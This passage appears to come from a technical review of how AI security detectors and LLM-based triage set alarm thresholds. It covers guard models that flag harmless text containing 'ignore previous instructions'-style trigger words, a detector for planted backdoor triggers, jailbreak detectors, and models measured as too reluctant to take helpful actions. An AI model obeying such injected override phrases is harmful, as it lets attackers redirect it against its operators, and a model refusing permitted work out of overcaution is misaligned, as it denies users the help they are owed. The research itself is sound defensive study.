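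### Is it a bias to believe the context?

Vouching for the code in the prompt also gives the model a kind of evidence. Shahriar and colleagues tested this by telling models who had written the code. Mistral Small 3's detection rate was 17.5 points lower than with the neutral introduction when they attributed the code to a senior security engineer, and 6.0 points higher when they attributed it to a newly hired junior developer. Most of the gap between the two therefore came from trust in the engineer rather than suspicion of the newcomer.

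Shahriar and colleagues count such shifts as bias. They argue that a warning sign might justify a closer look but shouldn't raise false alarms, because a closer look at harmless code would find nothing. This assumes the reviewer can tell whether code is vulnerable by reading it. A reviewer who remains unsure should take the author's record into account, and will then flag more code from inexperienced authors, both vulnerable and harmless. The same applies to an alert agent that learns a login came from a new employee.

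The models' explanations are better evidence of a fault. GPT-5.2 became more suspicious of the senior engineer's code, while most models became less suspicious. It called nine vulnerable code samples safe under both the neutral and the junior-developer introductions, but vulnerable under the senior one. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine, and in five it described a flaw that was clearly wrong. Its verdicts on these samples had become correct, mostly without a better reading of the code. An analyst who received a wrong explanation with an alert could waste hours looking for a flaw that didn't exist.

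### Telling a model how common attacks are

Instructions can also state the base rate. In the experiments that Kassin and colleagues described, investigators' bias towards guilt disappeared when they knew that exactly half the confessions were true. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, with prompts saying that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. The study compared six open models before and after *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

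Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the prompt. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, so the stated share mainly affected how readily the model answered "AI".

The models adjusted their odds in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount. Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' theorem the odds for every text should become 16 times as high. Before post-training, the models' odds rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 4. After it, five of the six models overreacted, with factors from about 39 to about 56,000. The factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B also fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt gave the same information but named the human share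 before the AI share. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in response to differences between texts, so some of the overreaction was not specific to base rates.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks, so a security model may well make the same kind of error. The errors are less likely to be the same size. The models tested were small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and their answers often failed to distinguish human from AI writing, which left them little to go on except the stated share. The shares were also far higher than the proportion of real attacks in a security centre. If a model overreacted to the statement that one alert in 1,000 is an attack, it would close alerts that it should pass on. Where a model gives informative probabilities, a developer can leave the base rate out of the prompt and apply Elkan's correction afterwards, so that the result doesn't depend on how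 the model interprets the rate.

### Moving the criterion from inside

Steering can move a model's criterion without changing its instructions. Dong and colleagues tried steering on some of the models they had tested with FlipAct, which uses physical problems such as the humidifier in a dry room. FlipAct also puts the humidifier in a wet room, where it does harm, so a model can't answer correctly just by knowing what a humidifier does.

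Dong and colleagues could measure the criterion well in 21 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Eighteen of these approved of helpful actions less often than they should have. Size didn't explain the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had values of +2.18 and −1.10.

Some models seemed cautious partly because they tended to answer "No". The researchers reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for most of the reluctance to act. The same preference could distort a security test. A model that tends to answer "No" will seem slow to raise an alarm if asked "Is this an attack?" and quick to raise one if asked "Is this harmless?", so an evaluator should ask both.

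A model's criterion in FlipAct was almost uncorrelated with its criterion on the tool-calling test When2Call (−0.01), so a developer can't measure a model's caution on one task and assume that it holds on another. Steering did carry over, but making models readier to act didn't always improve their performance. When Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 cases. It fell in only one when they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering. For benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adjusting the model's score for that word worked as well. Fifty examples may not be enough for security alerts, since a random sample of that size might contain no attacks.

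Zhou made a model readier to call buildings unsafe by adding a fear-related pattern to its activity. Zhou found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on frightening and neutral photographs, after removing pictures of disasters and damaged buildings. Adding it increased hits, but also raised false alarms from none of the 28 safer buildings to 10. When Zhou subtracted the pattern, the model flagged no buildings. A random pattern of the same strength had no significant effect, and neither did one associated with happiness. Zhou found no usable pattern for sadness, so the effect might belong to unpleasant emotions in general rather than to fear specifically.

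In its written descriptions of the pictures, the model described more severe damage on average both when Zhou added the pattern and when Zhou subtracted it. The verdicts moved in opposite directions, so the descriptions don't support the simple explanation that the model had begun to see more damage. Adding the pattern also changed other details, and the model gave the same construction type as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings. Steering had disturbed the model's perception of the buildings as well as its readiness to condemn them, which fits the fall in d'.

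Zhou didn't test whether a security prompt could produce the same pattern. An experimenter could look for it in a model's activity under security-first and neutral prompts, then check whether removing the pattern also removed the extra false alarms.

### Advising escalation

A model's national-security advice can also look like a judgement about an opponent. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these results don't show whether a model rated the opponent as hostile. A model could recommend a show of force because it predicts that a timid opponent will back down, or restraint because it predicts that a hostile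 one would start a war. The models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, but that difference concerns the country taking the action and needn't reflect any view of its opponent. To measure hostile attribution, an evaluator would have to ask the model what the opponent intends before asking what to do, as Dodge and colleagues did with the child in the puddle.

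## Detectors that mistake the unfamiliar for the hostile

A system prompt can change how readily a language model raises an alarm, but many security detectors can't be given instructions. An anomaly detector scores each event by how much it differs from a record of normal activity, and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless items. Either can raise a false alarm simply because an item is unlike anything in its training data.

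### From unusual to malicious

Suppose an account reads an average of 10,000 database rows an hour, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A detector with a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag an hour with 20,000 rows, which is five above the average. Canale also tested more elaborate detectors in the simulated company. One summarises each hour of activity by features such as the number of events, refused requests and bytes moved, and flags any hour more unusual than 99.5% of those in its training data. It raised 270 false alarms a day. Another predicts each event from the previous two and flags any event that is not among the ten most likely. It raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

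If nothing changes after training, a detector with a 99.5% cut-off will flag about one harmless hour in 200, even in a company that nobody attacks, so the cut-off isn't a probability of attack. Estimating that probability requires the likelihood ratio, which compares how often attacks look a certain way with how often harmless events do. A detector that learns only from normal activity can estimate only how often harmless events do. For example, a pattern that appears in one in 1,000 harmless logins and one in 1,000 malicious logins is rare, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

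Dorothy Denning based her influential 1987 model of intrusion detection on the assumption that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) replied that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. They noted that in many studies, researchers tested whether a detector found unusual activity without asking what that activity meant to the person who had to act on it, a problem they called the *semantic gap*. They added that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than attacks unlike any of them, and that ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless novelty is common.

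In one of Canale's experiments, a neural network learned from real records which accounts log in to which machines. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at predicting logins it hadn't seen, but only 0.56 at ranking attackers' logins as less likely than harmless ones. It had learned very well what was normal, but that barely helped it find attacks. On activity recorded from a single computer, the same kind of network scored 0.36 at separating attacks from harmless events, which means it usually rated the attacks as more ordinary.

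More context can narrow the gap. In the simulation, nightly backups raised one kind of network traffic to about 30 times its daytime level. A detector that ignored the time of day raised ten false alarms, all on backups, and found only 2 of the 14 attacks that copied unusual volumes of data. When Canale compared each hour with the same hour on other days, the detector found 7 and raised no false alarms. Like agent C, which couldn't see the on-call rota, the first detector lacked a fact that explained the harmless events.

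### First-time logins at a real laboratory

The real login records came from Los Alamos National Laboratory and covered 58 days, with about 18 million events a day. They included activity by a red team, a group authorized to attack the network. After the detectors had spent a week learning, 169 red-team cases remained for them to find, or about three a day.

The detector that flags a person's first login to a machine found 37% of the 169 red-team cases, but it also raised 32,000 false alarms a day. Those were only about 0.2% of the day's events, yet they came to roughly 26,000 for each case found. The attackers' logins looked like millions of harmless first logins. Stricter methods that combined several signals raised about three alerts a day and found nothing. Canale's detectors, when limited to 100 false alarms a day, found red-team activity only once, in an alert that covered 19 of the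 cases.

No cut-off would have solved this, so the fault is that the detector poorly distinguished hostile activity from harmless activity. The records came from one system, with no inventory of people and devices to explain why someone might use a new machine. A human analyst with only the same logs might have done no better.

Treating novelty as less suspicious can also make a detector miss attacks. Canale's recommended method for combining signals gives less weight to those that fire often. When the simulated company began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, a program's first appearance became common, and the method's detection rate for attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

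### Malware and unfamiliar build tools

A classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and benign activity has information about how likely an observation is under each. But it can learn any difference between the two sets of examples, including differences unrelated to harm.

Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on Windows malware and on harmless programs made with open-source build tools. Build tools turn code into runnable programs and leave traces in them. At a cut-off of 0.5, MalConv sent 0.09% of harmless programs from familiar tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect programs. It sent 29.9% of harmless programs built with a Microsoft tool absent from training. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, switching to the unfamiliar tool would raise the share of a company's new programs sent to the sandbox from about 0.2%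 to about 30%.

MalConv's scores were wrong, regardless of the cut-off. A low cut-off might be sensible here because sandboxing a harmless program does little damage, but MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files a score above 0.999, and any cut-off high enough to keep false alarms among them to 1% missed all the malware. The files contained enough evidence to do better, because a model that used their structural features, such as headers, still caught 99.2% of malware at a strict cut-off. MalConv therefore resembles agent A, whose estimate was too high, more than agent C. It had apparently learned to treat traces of familiar tools as signs of harmlessness. Reading only the first two megabytes of each file didn't cause this mistake, because a version that could read whole files made it too.

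The same kind of shortcut can make an attack look harmless. In Canale's collection of Mac programs, 65% of the malware available for training combined versions for two types of processor in one file, and none of the harmless programs did. A model that read file headers scored 0.999 on data like its training set. Its score fell to 0.54, close to chance, on two weeks of newer malware, only 17% of which used the combined format.

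### When the cut-off drifts

A detector can still rank attacks above harmless items after its cut-off no longer fits the data. Canale trained another malware classifier on three months of files and set the cut-off to give 0.1% false alarms. The actual rate was 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February, then returned to between 0.05% and 0.10% in the later months for which Canale gives figures. At February's rate, 10,000 harmless files would produce 62 false alarms instead of the expected ten. The classifier's ranking score never fell below 0.9986, so the fault in those two months was a misplaced cut-off. Because the ranking score alone would not have revealed the problem, Canale recommends monitoring the alarm rate. Monthly retraining lowered February's rate to 0.03% but left January's at 0.34%.

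Detectors that protect language models have the same weakness. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a method that looks for hidden triggers planted in a model by checking whether it accepts unusually few of the words proposed by a smaller model. Without any trigger, the acceptance rate averages 0.83 on mathematics problems but 0.68 on news summaries. A cut-off chosen on mathematics could therefore flag harmless summaries, although the method still separates triggered from clean summaries fairly well (0.874 on the ranking scale). *Beyond AUROC* (2026) discusses detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Developers often set the cut-off on carefully selected harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate may be very different on real users' messages. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reports that when cloud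 systems change, fixed cut-offs can lead to either excessive false alarms or very few detections.

Updating a detector can itself cause drift, because retraining changes its scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes rescaling each new version's scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. In a test at Cisco, the rates stayed within 2.3% of their targets in relative terms, for targets between 0.1% and 10%, so a target of 0.1% might have produced 0.102%. The method assumes that harmless activity changes slowly compared with attacks. A new build tool breaks that assumption by suddenly changing what harmless activity looks like. Rescaling also can't repair a detector that ranks harmless files above malware.

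### Guard models and the word "ignore"

Guard models that screen text also learn shortcuts. Many look for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or document to make a language model disobey its operator. Such attacks often include a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", so a guard can do well in training by treating the word "ignore" as a sign of attack.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test of how often detectors mistake harmless text for attacks. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a language model and three human reviewers remove irrelevant ones. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one of these trigger words, a third with two and a third with three. The guard ProtectAIv2 classed a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code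 as an attack, and its attention weights were far higher on the word "ignore" than on the rest of the sentence.

ProtectAIv2 passed 86% of ordinary harmless text but only 57% of NotInject. Li and Liu call such errors *over-defence* and describe 57% as close to random guessing. NotInject contains no attacks, so a guard that never raised an alarm would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.7% but caught only 28% of attacks in the other tests. Three other guards passed less than 6% of NotInject, but they also flagged most ordinary harmless text, so trigger words explain only some of their errors. ProtectAIv2 is the clearest example of the shortcut because it did much better on ordinary text than on NotInject.

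To remove this bias from their own guard, Li and Liu tested it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an injection, so any entry the guard classified as an attack revealed a bias against that word. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences with random combinations of these words, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch.

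The new guard, InjecGuard, passed 87% of NotInject, compared with 64% when trained without the extra sentences, and caught slightly more attacks (77%, up from 76%). With NotInject as the set of harmless events, its sensitivity rose from about 1.07 to 1.89, so the retraining improved its ability to tell attacks from harmless text as well as reducing false alarms. Using 2,000 sentences instead of 1,000 raised sensitivity only a little further, to 2.01. The larger set mainly made the guard raise fewer alarms of both kinds, moving the criterion from about +0.20 to +0.45, so it passed 93% of NotInject but caught only 71% of attacks.

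The test may overstate how well the method works. Li and Liu used the same language model and the same instructions to write both the training sentences and NotInject, so InjecGuard was trained on sentences very similar in style to those in the test.

### Guard models in 2026

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests for false alarms with 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and prompt injection, 600 written for the purpose and 872 taken from public collections. A guard that made almost no errors on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. Shire and Kim haven't tested whether training examples closer to the public prompts would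 help.

They also tried every cut-off for the three types of guard that they trained. None kept detection high on ordinary data while limiting false alarms on the public prompts to 10%; the lowest average false-alarm rate for any type was about 23%. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't be the whole explanation. Two people who independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts disagreed about only one, so the prompts contained enough evidence to judge and the guards misclassified them anyway, as MalConv did. Shire and Kim found that the main cause of the false alarms was text with the form of an injection, whatever its purpose. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a guard would wrongly block ordinary users.

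A detector's false alarm rate can also depend on the kind of assistant it guards. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of these requests for a programming assistant and 82% for a travel assistant. *CAPTURE* also reports that, for five of the assistants, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless requests and missed at least 98% of attacks. Reversing its answers would have made it almost perfect, which suggests a mistake in the test, such as swapped labels, more than a property of InjecGuard.

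Several recent guards make almost no errors on NotInject itself. The table gives false alarms as a percentage of the 113 sentences at each level. The figures for ProtectAIv2 and InjecGuard come from Li and Liu, and the rest come from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026).

| Guard | Looks for | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | Injection | 23.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
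| InjecGuard | Injection | 8.9 | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Granite Guardian | Harmful content | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | Harmful content | 0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| WildGuard | Harmful content | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Harmful content | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| NemoGuard | Harmful content | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful content | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Harmful content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | Harmful content | 0 | 0 | 0 |

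The low figures are weaker evidence of progress than they appear. The guards in the lower rows detect requests about subjects such as violence, so their training was unlikely to teach them that "ignore" is suspicious. Most of their increases are also only one to four sentences, though Granite Guardian's rise from 2 sentences to 12 is harder to attribute to chance. But the sets also differ in subject matter, since technical questions make up 41 of the sentences with three trigger words and only 16 of those with one.

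Lek and colleagues gave these guards a fairer test, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous because they contain words associated with harmful content, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models 72%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 4. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2%, but it was also among the weakest at identifying harmful content, so its false-alarm rate is low partly because it rarely flags anything.

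Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. For many guards, the estimated probability that the prompt was harmful jumped from low to near certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. In another test, the researchers kept a model's safe reply the same and changed only the user's request from safe to unsafe. Qwen3Guard called the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points more often. These are errors in the estimate, because the guards were supposed to judge only the reply.

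Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates the likelihood ratio by comparing how well the whole text fits the label "safe" with how well it fits "unsafe". Its verdict on the safe replies changed in only 6% of cases, and its stated probabilities were the most accurate of the guards tested. It still flagged 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

Developers often combine several detectors, and each can rely on its own shortcuts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one detector to an injection filter raised the number of NotInject sentences the filter wrongly flagged from 3 to 13.

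### Can a classifier attribute hostility?

MalConv turns a file's bytes into a number, which is high when the bytes resemble files that people labelled as malware. It has no concept of a programmer who wants to do harm, so its errors differ from those of a child who decides that a bump was deliberate, since the child has at least considered another person's intentions.

Hostile attribution bias is defined by the judgement, not by the process behind it. "Malware" and "injection" are labels for things made to do harm, so a malware score of 0.999 for a harmless program is a more hostile judgement than the evidence warrants. Evaluators can measure this error much as they would in a person. Aggressive children, too, may rely more on quick associations than on careful reasoning about motives.

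This defence of the term works less well for anomaly detectors, because a score above the 99.5% cut-off means only that an event is rare. Hostile attribution happens only if an analyst or another program then treats the event as an attack, which is the step Sommer and Paxson criticised.

The term "hostile attribution" can also mislead people about how to fix the fault. Someone who suspects an administrator of theft may reconsider on learning that she was on call. A guard that reads one message at a time and has no access to other records can't use such information, and Li and Liu improved theirs with more harmless examples. An evaluator can test whether the term fits by keeping an event the same and changing only the evidence about intent. If the system responds to that evidence but still overestimates hostility, "hostile attribution" is a reasonable name. If its verdict never changes, "learned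 shortcut" is more accurate for a classifier like MalConv, and "novelty alarm" for an anomaly detector.

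## Training experiments with unequal penalties

Developers can change how readily an agent raises an alarm by changing the rewards and penalties it receives in training. Elkan's rule gives the alarm threshold that any set of rewards and penalties implies, so we can compare it with the trained agent's behavior. In experiments with ransomware detectors, triage models and network defenders, only the ransomware detectors ended up close to the predicted threshold.

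### A ransomware detector with a 4:1 penalty

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained detectors on 2,000 Windows programs, half of them ransomware and half harmless. They ran each program in a sandbox and summarised its behaviour, such as the files it renamed and the connections it attempted, in 103 numbers. The detector classified one program at a time as "ransomware" or "benign" and received a reward. Its answer did not affect which program came next, so this was ordinary classification taught by reinforcement learning.

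The study compared two sets of rewards across four learning algorithms, four settings for the weight of future rewards, five data splits and three random seeds, for 480 runs in all.

| Outcome | Equal penalties | Unequal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | +1 |
| Missed ransomware | −1 | −2 |
| False alarm | −1 | −0.5 |

The unequal penalties seem to make a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the threshold at 20%. But a detector that makes an error also loses the +1 it would have earned for a correct answer. If p is the probability that a program is ransomware, an alarm earns on average

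p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5,

and silence earns

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p.

Raising the alarm earns more reward when p is above 1/3, whereas the threshold would be 1/2 with equal penalties. A miss is therefore only twice as bad as a false alarm, as Ferdous and colleagues also calculate. To make it four times as bad without changing the other rewards, they would have needed a penalty of −5 for a miss.

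The study's main comparison uses DDQN, an algorithm that learns the expected reward of each answer. Switching to the unequal penalties reduced missed ransomware by 43%, from 14 programs in 1,000 to 8. False alarms rose by 0.20 percentage points, from 7 in 1,000 to 9.

That run was the best of the 480 by the study's own criterion, which puts a low miss rate first, so it probably overstates the method's benefit. With the same algorithm and settings but the other two random seeds, false alarms rose from 7 to 10 and from 6 to 17. Over all three seeds, misses fell from 40 to 26 (35%) and false alarms rose from 20 to 36 (80%). Across all the algorithms and settings, the average miss rate fell from 3.01% to 2.22%, a 26% fall, although the paper's abstract gives 43% for this figure too.

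The three DDQN seeds fit the theory well. Halving the penalty ratio should move the criterion, c, by ln(1/2) / d', which is about −0.15 for a detector this accurate. It moved by −0.19, while d' hardly changed (4.69 and 4.64). The new penalties made the detector more likely to raise an alarm but no better at recognising ransomware.

Penalties don't always work this predictably. Ferdous and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with misses weighted five times as heavily as false alarms. This should have given it a threshold of 1/6 and led to more false alarms than misses. Instead, it missed 2.5% of the ransomware and flagged 1.2% of the harmless programs. Perhaps it made so few errors on its training examples that the penalties had little effect.

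An evaluator can't tell from a miss rate whether the unequal penalties produced a detector like agent B, with accurate estimates and a low threshold, or one like agent A, with inflated estimates. DDQN's expected rewards for its two answers should differ by 4.5p − 1.5, so the evaluator could check by solving for p and comparing it with how often such programs turn out to be ransomware.

### The same detector where ransomware is rare

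A rise of 0.20 percentage points in the false alarm rate matters more when ransomware is rare than when it makes up half the programs. If a company checked a million programs and 100 were ransomware, then at the rates from the main comparison, the unequal penalties would raise the average number of ransomware programs caught from 98.6 to 99.2 and the number of false alarms from about 7,000 to 9,000. That is roughly 3,300 more false alarms for each additional ransomware program caught, and only about 1% of all alarms would be real.

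Even this change could be worthwhile. Ferdous and colleagues cite an average ransomware recovery cost of $1.53 million in 2025. If every miss led to such an incident, the change would pay for itself as long as a false alarm cost less than about $460. The limit falls to about $130 if the calculation uses the average rates of the three seeds. Quarantining a program for a few minutes would probably cost less than either amount, but halting a hospital's records system by mistake could cost far more.

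The balanced training data lowered the threshold much more than the penalties did. By Elkan's correction, a program that the detector rates at 50% on balanced data has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ransomware at this company. The unequal penalties halve that threshold to about 1 in 20,000. Someone who saw only the 4:1 penalties might expect the detector to act at a 20% chance of ransomware. Ferdous and colleagues advise recalculating the ratio wherever the mix of programs differs from theirs.

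### Rewarding a model for closing alerts

Canale trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, to triage alerts from the simulated company. The model first learned from examples with the correct verdicts. Canale then trained it further with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. For each alert, the model writes a group of eight answers, and a program scores each one. To calculate an answer's *advantage*, the program subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

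The simulator records which events belong to attacks, so Canale could score the answers automatically. The table gives the reward for each verdict. The model also received smaller rewards for citing events from the attack and smaller penalties for inventing events. The calculation below omits these smaller amounts.

| Verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
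| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more than review when p is below 0.4. Labeling the alert "malicious" earns the most when p is above 0.5, so review is the best choice only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. These rewards would suit a company where wrongly closing an attack is only 1.5 times as bad as reviewing a harmless alert.

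Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training to see how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. The test used 170 alerts from familiar attack types, 83 from the types left out, and 159 false alarms. The last column of the table shows the true chance of attack below which the model in effect closed an alert. This threshold is calculated from the model's errors on familiar attacks and false alarms, assuming the usual two bell curves.

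| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Unseen types closed | False alarms closed | Threshold in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, one pass | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% | 52% |
| Examples, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% | 24% |
| One pass, then GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 92% |
| Run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% | 70% |
| Run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% | 70% |
| Run with a limit on drift | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 72% |
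| Run 2, five-fold penalty | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% | 74% |
| Run 3, five-fold penalty | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% | 77% |

The starting model wrongly closed 36% of attacks of unseen types, and the six GRPO runs closed 43% to 86%. The GRPO runs also closed more familiar attacks and more false alarms. On familiar attacks, d' stayed at about 2.5 or rose slightly, to at most 2.9, so GRPO mainly made the model readier to close alerts. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent this. In contrast, a second pass through the examples made the model wrongly close far fewer attacks, while it still closed 89% of the false alarms.

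The result for unseen types depends heavily on one kind of attack, the use of emergency access when there is no emergency, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. The model closed 25 of those 56 before GRPO and between 41 and 55 after it in the runs with the original penalty. These alerts are a hard and realistic case because they closely resemble an engineer's legitimate response to an incident.

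Canale suggests that GRPO taught the model to close alerts whenever p was below 0.4, and that the model gave unseen types the lowest values of p. The thresholds in the table make this harder to accept, because the starting model already behaved as if it closed alerts with up to a 52% chance of attack. A reward that favours closing only below 40% should have made it pass more alerts on. Canale could still be right if the model's estimates were much too low even for familiar attacks, the reverse of agent A's fault. Nobody can check this from the model's answers, because every first-stage example stated a confidence of 0.9 and the model learned to repeat it.

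The threshold moved the other way in one further run, in which Canale included every attack type in training. After the first stage, the model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts, and GRPO reduced this to 16%. By the same calculation, the threshold fell from about 89% to 80%. Canale suggests that GRPO may move models towards a particular balance of errors, whichever side they start from. If so, that balance corresponds to a threshold far from the 40% that the reward table implies.

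### How normalising rewards can cancel a penalty

In Canale, a larger penalty for closing attacks did not consistently make the model close fewer of them. The penalty was raised from 1 to 5, which lowers the alarm threshold implied by the rewards from 40% to about 15%. With one random seed, the share of unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43%, but with another it rose slightly, from 68% to 70%. The share of familiar attacks it closed barely changed with either seed.

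GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why. Suppose the alert is an attack, seven of the eight answers send it for review and one closes it. With the original penalty, the rewards are seven of +0.5 and one of −1. Their average is 0.31 and their standard deviation is 0.53, so the closure has an advantage of

(−1 − 0.31) / 0.53 = −2.47.

With the five-fold penalty, the average falls to −0.19, but the standard deviation grows to 1.94, and the advantage is

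(−5 + 0.19) / 1.94 = −2.47.

The larger penalty has made no difference, because it increased the spread of the rewards and the closure's distance from the average by the same factor. It can matter when the group also contains a "malicious" verdict, which earns a third level of reward, but the effect may still be small. In a group with four "malicious" verdicts, three requests for review and one closure, the five-fold penalty changes the closure's advantage only from −2.30 to −2.46.

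The same arithmetic can erase the difference between the penalties for a miss and a false alarm. All eight answers in a group concern one alert, which is either an attack or harmless, so GRPO never compares the two kinds of error directly. If the alert is harmless and seven answers close it while one sends it for review, the needless review also gets an advantage of −2.47. In groups like these, training penalizes a needless review as heavily as a closed attack, whatever penalties the reward table assigns.

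Elkan showed that changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as changing the penalties for errors. This approach should still work despite the normalisation, because adding attack alerts increases the number of groups in which closing the alert is the wrong answer. Canale's penalty experiment doesn't test this approach.

The runs also gave the model little to learn from. When all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. After the first stage of training, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any effect. With so few, chance could explain much of the difference between runs, although it is less likely to explain why all six runs closed more attacks.

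### When restoring a clean machine pays

Restoring a machine that no attacker has touched is a cyber-defence agent's equivalent of a false alarm. Sandoval and colleagues list the penalties in the second CAGE challenge: 1 point for restoring a machine, 0.1 per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 for disruption of the operational server.

The defender loses one point for restoring a machine whether or not it was compromised, just as Nesse's animal uses energy by fleeing whether or not there is a lion. If restoring a compromised machine would prevent L points of later penalties, restoring improves the expected score whenever the chance of compromise is above 1/L.

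| What the restoration would prevent | Penalty avoided | Restoring pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user machine for 10 turns | 1 | Never (breaks even at 100%) |
| Attacker controls a user machine for 50 turns | 5 | 20% |
| Attacker controls a server for 10 turns | 10 | 10% |
| Attacker controls a server for 50 turns | 50 | 2% |
| Ten turns of disruption at the operational server | 100 | 1% |

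With 50 turns left to play, restoring a server at the threshold could therefore be the right choice even if 49 out of 50 such restorations were needless. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't come back. If the attacker did, restoring would be less worthwhile. It also ignores the attacker's use of user machines to reach the servers, which would make restoring those machines more worthwhile. A defender can also analyse a machine before restoring it, which takes only a turn.

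Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) explain in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* that the one-point penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption to ordinary users. The penalty is the same for an idle laptop as for a server that the whole company is using, so whether an agent's threshold suits a real network depends on how well that number matches the disruption that restoring each machine would cause.

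Agents trained on these rewards do favour the servers. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained 25 agents in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the same challenge. In 100 turns, the agents restored machines 86 times on average, including the three enterprise servers 57 times and the five user machines only 16 times. Bates et al. argue that this is a weakness of the rewards, since an attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers.

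The agents in the 2026 study restored machines almost constantly, but this seems to come from incomplete learning and not from the CAGE rewards requiring a low threshold. The study used standard training settings without tuning them. Its agents lost about 99 points per 100 turns, 86 of them as penalties for their own restorations. In the 2023 study, agents based on the challenge's winning entry lost only 16 points against the same kind of attacker under the same rewards, so they can't have restored machines more than 16 times.

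The 2023 study also showed that an agent's behaviour depends on more than the ratios between penalties. Bates and colleagues divided every penalty by ten, which leaves every threshold in the table unchanged. The trained agents did as well as before against an attacker that already knew the network's layout, but against one that had to explore it, they lost 43.7 points per 100 turns by the original scoring, up from 17.0. The smaller penalties had weakened the signal from which the agents learned.

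### Sparse rewards and costly actions

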